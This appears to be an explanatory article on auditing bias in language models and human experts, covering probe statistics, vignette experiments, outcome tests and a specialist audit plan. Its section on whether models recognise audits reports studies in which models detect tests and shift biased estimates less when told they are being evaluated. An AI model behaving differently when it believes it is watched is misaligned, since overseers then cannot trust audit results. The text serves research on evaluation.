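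Auditors often test probes on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence reveals the group. Hai and Li tried this with six models and four contrasts: gender, race, religion and age. The probe's AUC was 1.00 in all 24 cases, so the test could not distinguish the models. In realistic text, most sentences mention no group. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

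Their theory predicts this fall. Let α be the share of texts that reveal the group, and s the distance between the two groups' representations relative to the spread within each group. The best AUC that any probe can reach is

AUC = α² × Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula considers one text drawn from each group. Both texts reveal their group with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and otherwise the probe can only guess. In all six models s was so large that both values of Φ were almost 1, and the formula shortens to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. For α = 0.3 this gives 0.755. The real probes did slightly worse, mainly because they had only 300 texts to learn from.

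The same formula gives the required sample size. With n test texts, half from each group, chance makes the AUC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a signal when the expected AUC is about 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5. An ideal probe therefore needs 32 test texts if 30% of the texts reveal the group, and about 870 if only 5% do.

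Hai and Li turn this into a procedure for reporting results. The auditor counts the texts that mention a group ("marked" texts), chooses the smallest separation s worth detecting, and calculates how many texts the test needs. If there are too few, the auditor either reports that the audit is underpowered or adds marked texts and recalculates. If there are enough, the auditor trains the probe, runs the test, and reports any negative result as "no linear signal of at least this size, at this share of marked texts".

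Auditors often reuse their texts by repeatedly dividing them into training and test sets, and treating these divisions as independent evidence can produce too many false positives. When Hai and Li did this with five divisions of random numbers, which contained no real effect, the significance test gave a false positive in 22 to 37% of cases instead of 5%. They corrected this by assuming 1.4 times as much random variation, which roughly doubles the number of texts required.

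A successful probe does not by itself show bias, because a model has to represent the difference between "he" and "she" to understand a sentence. We would expect an AUC of 1.00 from a fair model too. Hai and Li came closer to measuring bias by taking a probe trained to separate men from women and applying it to sentences about people's jobs that didn't mention gender. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This shows that the models had linked jobs to genders, but the experiment covered only 16 occupations and did not test whether the link affects any decision.

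The models were also small and mostly old, including four versions of GPT-2. The sentences came from templates, and when a language model rephrased them more naturally, the measured separation fell by about half. An auditor who uses template sentences to calculate a sample size may therefore choose one that is too small.

### Can a model tell that it is being audited?

A model might also get a clean result because it recognises the test and behaves differently than it would with a real user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models can recognise tests by asking each model whether 746 transcripts came from tests (413) or ordinary use (333). The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

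Only 21 transcripts in the collection came from the Korean version of BBQ and Discrim-Eval, and the published scores do not separate them from the other tests. The researchers also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so may never consider the question during an audit, or may consider it and answer as usual.

Vohra and Ravikiran studied whether models recognize bias audits. When models saw several profiles together with an obvious demographic contrast, they described 89% of these sets, in their own words, as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of disguised sets. But they also described 89% of the sets as bias tests when the profiles differed in an irrelevant detail instead of race or sex. The models may therefore have been responding to a row of nearly identical profiles. When the possible answers included a fairness test, the models chose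 it for every one of these control sets.

None of this shows that recognising a test changes a model's decisions. In an exploratory rerun, Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before rating job applicants. The demographic difference shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the share of sets recognised as tests rose only from 62% to 64%. Unless the reduction was due to chance, something other than recognition must have caused it.

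An experiment on another kind of bias suggests that models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate above a certain number (or below it, in other versions) would send money to a good cause. Many models shifted their estimates in the direction that would trigger the donation. When the prompt began by saying it was part of an evaluation, the shift became much smaller in most of the models tested and almost vanished in Claude Opus 4.7.

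The statement may have worked as a warning to be careful, so the experiment does not prove that models hide a bias when they notice a test on their own. Betley and colleagues also found that most models rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. The experiment still gives auditors a reason to avoid making a test obvious. Paired tests make this easier because the auditor can send the two versions in separate requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile at a time, the models never described the task as a bias test.

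## How can bias be found when expert judgement is the only standard?

Suppose that, among patients with chest pain, a hospital's doctors refer 40% of men and 30% of women for a heart scan (invented figures). A company plans to train a model on these decisions and asks an auditor whether they are biased against women.

The records fit two explanations. Perhaps 40% of the men and 30% of the women need the scan, and the doctors refer exactly those patients. Or perhaps 40% of both sexes need it, and the doctors miss a quarter of the women who do. Both produce the same referrals, so no algorithm can tell which is true from the referrals alone, however many the hospital supplies.

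The equation used earlier to correct an LLM judge shows what is missing:

referral rate = s × need + f × (1 − need)

Here "need" is the share of a group that needs the scan, s is the share of those patients whom doctors refer, and f is the share of the other patients whom doctors refer. For women, the auditor knows that the left-hand side is 30% but none of the three quantities on the right. Equal referral rates would leave the same doubt about bias, because women might need the scan more often.

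Comparing men and women with similar files helps only partly. A doctor may have noticed something relevant and not written it down. The file may also reflect unequal treatment, in which case the comparison hides the bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders use a borrower's neighbourhood to discriminate by race. An analysis that compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would miss this discrimination.

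### Invented patients

Researchers can keep patients' need equal by using vignettes, which are short written or filmed cases about invented patients. They can produce versions of a case that differ only in the patient's group. Unlike in the paired test from hiring, each doctor usually sees only one version, chosen at random, because a doctor would notice two nearly identical patients. Researchers then compare the judgements of doctors who saw different versions.

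*Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care* (2026) describes such an experiment. Participants read about a Black or White, male or female patient whose case was otherwise identical. The researchers counted how many participants listed lupus among their first three guesses, and how many settled on it after seeing laboratory results. Because the researchers wrote the case, they knew the right answer. A gap between patient groups would still need interpreting. Lupus is far more common in women than in men, so a doctor who thinks of it sooner for a woman is responding to a real difference in prevalence, but this may also delay diagnosis for men who have lupus.

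A vignette study can also miss bias because people know how they ought to answer. *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* (2025) found no consistent or substantial effect of a patient's gender, age, social status, migration background or sexual orientation. About three-quarters of the students considered the cases realistic or fairly realistic. But they reported wanting to help nearly everyone and expected nearly everyone to cooperate, so their answers had little room to differ between patients. The students were also reporting attitudes, and they might still make unequal decisions about treatment.

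Language models can read every version of a case, which makes much larger tests possible. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to advise no further testing for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

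The income gap is a bias by the standard of equal care for equal clinical need, since a patient's salary has no bearing on what a scan would show. The experiment does not establish whether poorer patients got too few scans or richer ones too many. Other labels are harder to judge. A doctor might reasonably change a discharge plan for a homeless patient. A sixfold difference in mental health referrals is much harder to defend, and clinical guidelines did not support the differences.

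The problem persists in newer tests. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5 with the same number of labels, plus a version with no label. GPT-5 was no better than the older GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. The unlabelled version is useful because it shows which groups the model treats differently from its default. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that the biases varied by model and task. Qwen, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

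Vignette experiments hold the contents of the patient's file fixed, so they cannot detect bias in how real files are compiled. If doctors ask women fewer questions about chest pain, for example, women's files will contain less evidence than men's.

### Hit rates

An auditor can use later outcomes to look for bias in decisions about real patients, without knowing everything the doctors knew. The economist Gary Becker proposed what researchers now call the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups turn out well. In the hospital, the auditor would compare the hit rates for men and women, meaning the share of referred patients in whom the scan finds disease. If the hit rate is higher for women, the doctors seem to demand stronger evidence before referring a woman than before referring a man.

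Hit rates can differ even when everyone faces the same rule. Suppose doctors refer anyone whose risk of disease is at least 50%. In one group, each patient's risk is either 80% or 20%, and in another it is either 60% or 20%. The doctors refer only the higher-risk patients in each group, so the hit rates are 80% and 60%. The first group appears to face a stricter threshold, although the threshold is the same. Bias would show in how doctors treat patients close to the threshold, but a hit rate averages over everyone above it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

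Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. They proposed jointly estimating each group's threshold and distribution of risk. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the data alone do not determine these estimates, which also depend on the shape the researcher assumes for the risk distribution.

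Their alternative reports discrimination against a group only if its members receive favourable decisions less often and those decisions succeed more often. The test assumes that as risk rises, one group's share of the people at that level of risk either keeps rising or keeps falling, which means that one group has higher risks throughout. If both groups faced the same threshold, the group with lower risks would receive favourable decisions less often, and those decisions would also succeed less often. A group that receives fewer favourable decisions but has a higher success rate must therefore face a higher threshold.

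Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law exams, bail and policing. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Medicine may violate the condition, because some diseases are easier to recognise in one group. Suppose that at the hospital 30% of women have a risk of 80%, 40% of men have a risk of 60%, and everyone else has a risk of 20%. If the doctors refer every patient whose risk is above 50%, they refer 30% of women and 40% of men, with hit rates of 80% and 60%. The referral rates and the hit rates both suggest discrimination against women, even though the doctors applied the same threshold to everyone.

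If the standard is instead that ill patients should have the same chance of a scan, women are at a slight disadvantage. Out of every 100 men, 36 have the disease and the doctors refer 24 of them, or 67%. Out of every 100 women, 38 have it and the doctors refer 24 of them, or 63%. The auditor can calculate these percentages only by knowing how many unreferred patients are ill, which the hospital's scans do not show.

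### When the outcome is the wrong one

An outcome can be a poor measure of need. In the classic example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs were the sickest.

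The software's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found almost no bias. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so ranking patients by accurate cost predictions made Black patients seem healthier than they were.

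The study's best-known result comes from a simulation, which found that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced White patients with sicker Black patients by using health records from the year being predicted, which no real program would have in advance. The researchers also trained new models on earlier records, which gives a better estimate of what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and nearly twice that, 26.7%, when it predicted chronic conditions.

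A count of diagnosed conditions may have a milder version of the same fault, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results and found that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for spotting such a distorted target early. A demonstration on the same problem compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The method would help a hospital with few records, but only if someone has already thought of a better target to include. For a model trained on referrals, the referral is the equivalent of cost in this example.

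### Experts who receive cases at random

If cases are assigned to experts at random, each expert gets a similar mix. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this to study New York City judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. New York tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. The paper's main measure of misconduct also counts new arrests, but its main finding holds under other definitions. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody scans the patients whom doctors send home.

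If a judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the true rate for all of that judge's defendants. Because defendants are assigned to judges effectively at random, that rate would apply to the other judges' defendants too. No such judge existed in New York, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient ones. They did this separately for Black and White defendants, then used the two rates to estimate how differently judges treated people with the same potential for misconduct.

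Judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history and type of crime, this remaining gap fell to 3.5 points. Adjusting for more characteristics can hide part of the disparity because earlier unequal treatment may have affected those characteristics.

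The result depends on the extrapolation and on misconduct being the right outcome to measure. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will rearrest more of the people who live there. Arnold and colleagues say that their method takes such earlier discrimination as given and measures only the discrimination that judges add.

A hospital could use the same idea if patients see whichever doctor is on duty. Suppose one doctor refers 95% of women for scans, and the scans find disease in 39% of those referred, or 37 of every 100 women the doctor sees. The five not referred could all be healthy or all be ill, so the true rate of disease among women lies between 37% and 42%. If the doctor also refers 95% of men and the scans find disease in 37% of those referred, the rate for men lies between 35% and 40%.

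Another doctor on the same rota finds disease in 24 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. That doctor therefore finds 60 to 69% of the ill men and 57 to 65% of the ill women. These ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell whether the doctor misses disease more often in men or in women. Sampling error aside, the auditor can rule out a gap of more than about 12 points against women, which would have been impossible from the referrals alone.

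Raw gaps between groups are not comparable across experts, even when cases are assigned at random. Arnold and colleagues show that differences in risk between groups of defendants distort each judge's gap by a different amount, depending on how that judge treats risky and safe defendants. A hospital that ranked its doctors by the raw difference between men's and women's referrals could discipline the wrong doctors.

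### Second opinions on the same file

An auditor who has neither outcomes nor random assignment can test for sex bias by asking other experts to judge the same files with the first decision and the patient's sex hidden. Suppose the first doctors referred 40% of the men and 30% of the women. If the second group would refer 40% of the men and 36% of the women, knowing the patient's sex probably lowered the first doctors' referrals of women. The test works only where sex is medically irrelevant, and a list of medicines may reveal the patient's sex anyway. The second group also relies on whatever the first doctors chose to write down.

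Experts often disagree even about the same case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall and 48% of the time for one borderline condition. When pathologists saw slides of that condition a second time, they agreed with their own earlier reading in 53% of cases.

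Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. It includes 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all decisions were positive, two people deciding at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.37.

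Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians grading more strictly than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to individual physicians being inconsistent. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. A kappa of 0.37 implies that these differences account for roughly a quarter of the 81.8%, and that most of the rest is disagreement.

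In the same study, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medical question was uncertain, almost the same as for cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). An auditor should therefore be able to reduce disagreement by giving graders more complete cases, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Because 94.1% of the cases had just two graders, most disagreements were ties, with no majority to show which view was unusual.

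Experts, like LLM judges, can agree because they share a mistake. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, compared 90 physicians, mostly residents, with a separate, more senior group of 45 on the same 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups was substantial, but it was weakest on plausible answers that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement between separate groups is good evidence that the grading is repeatable, but it cannot rule out a bias that both groups learned in medical school.

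Suppose all the specialists in a country use the same cut-off for a blood test, and researchers set that cut-off by studying men. The specialists will agree with one another, and vignettes will find no bias because men and women with the same test result are treated identically. Only patient outcomes will show that the specialists miss more ill women. A vignette experiment would, however, reveal a shared habit such as attributing women's chest pain to anxiety, even if the specialists agreed closely about every file.

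### Essays and their markers

Automated essay scoring raises the same problem, because developers judge the software by comparing its marks with human marks. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 school essays that people had already marked from 1 to 6. The model's marks were about 0.9 points lower than the human marks on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students.

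The general difference is ordinary severity, and adding 0.9 to every mark would remove it. The further 0.2 points are a difference between groups, but they do not show whether the model or the human markers caused it. The model may undervalue something in these students' writing, or the markers may have been generous to them. Even if the gap had been zero, the model might have copied the markers' bias.

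An education authority could check for bias by having new markers read typed copies with no names, or by testing which set of marks better predicts the students' later results. Like any outcome, later results can themselves be biased, since teachers may grade the same students unequally later on.

### When experts see the model's answer first

Many companies save time by having people check a model's suggestion instead of judging each item from scratch. If the suggestion pulls reviewers towards it, an effect called anchoring, their verdicts will contain some of the model's bias. Several reviewers who see the same suggestion may also make the same mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that quality measures based on agreement between reviewers can then be too high.

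In one study, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Asking workers to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure led them to reject fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

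The workers were not experts, and all of them saw suggestions, so the experiment shows who resists bad suggestions but not how much worse people do with suggestions than without them. Researchers can measure that by recording each decision before and after the advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a trial that did this. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, and could revise their decisions after consulting an AI. By the sample-size formula given for hiring tests, a trial with about 25 physicians per video can reliably detect a difference between the two patients only if it is at least about 37 percentage points.

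People who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it, so comparing their answers before and after they see advice can understate its influence. Randomly withholding the advice avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of about 30 months that randomly determined whether a judge received an algorithm's risk scores before deciding on bail. Decisions tended to be stricter in cases with higher scores even when the judge had not seen the scores, presumably because the judge and the algorithm were responding to some of the same facts. A high rate of agreement between doctors and a model is therefore poor evidence that the doctors are following it.

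Experts may also fail to correct a bias they could have noticed. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors reviewed patients' details before enrolling them in the care programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness at each score had been picked.

### An audit with 20 specialists

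The following plan is for the hospital example. Its numbers are based on a panel of 20 heart specialists who can each spare about 21 hours and take five minutes per file.

1. Write down the standard and the decision rule. Here, patients with the same clinical need should receive the same decision, sex may count only where a named guideline gives it a role, and a gap of more than 5 percentage points matters.
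2. Recruit specialists from different hospitals and medical schools, and record where they trained.
3. Prepare 120 files with complete information, each in a male and a female version. Have two doctors outside the panel remove any file in which the patient's sex should change the decision.
4. Give each specialist 60 male and 60 female versions at random, and never both versions of one file. Ten specialists then see each version. They work alone and see neither the original decision nor a model's suggestion.
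5. Repeat 12 of the files some weeks later to measure how consistent each specialist is.
6. Add 80 unaltered files from a clinic that scanned everyone regardless of the doctor's opinion. Choose 20 ill and 20 healthy patients of each sex, and calculate s and f for men and women.
7. Finish with 40 new files, and attach a model's suggestion to a random half of them for each specialist. Make some suggestions deliberately wrong, equally often for men and for women.
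8. Analyse the decisions with a mixed-effects model that has terms for the specialist and the file, and publish the gap with its confidence interval.

The fourth step produces 2,400 decisions. Suppose the specialists refer about 35% of patients, half of the variation in their decisions comes from differences between files, and the gap between their referral rates for men and women varies from specialist to specialist with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The audit then has an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of about 5 points, which matches the decision rule.

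Even with an unlimited number of files, the margin of error for specialists in general would be about 2.3 points with 20 specialists and about 6 with five. In the sixth step, with 20 ill patients of each sex, the margin of error for the difference in s is 20 to 30 points, so this step can detect only a large difference unless the clinic can supply more files.

A gap in the fourth step means the specialists treat equal files differently, and the company should not train a model on their referrals without correcting for it. If the fourth step shows no gap but the specialists miss more ill women in the sixth, the fault is probably in the shared criteria or in what women's files contain. If neither step shows a gap, and both are precise enough to detect one that matters, unequal need more likely explains the difference between the 40% and the 30%. Before accepting that explanation, the auditor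 should check whether general practitioners send women to the hospital later than men, and have a few specialists trained in another country judge a sample of the files.
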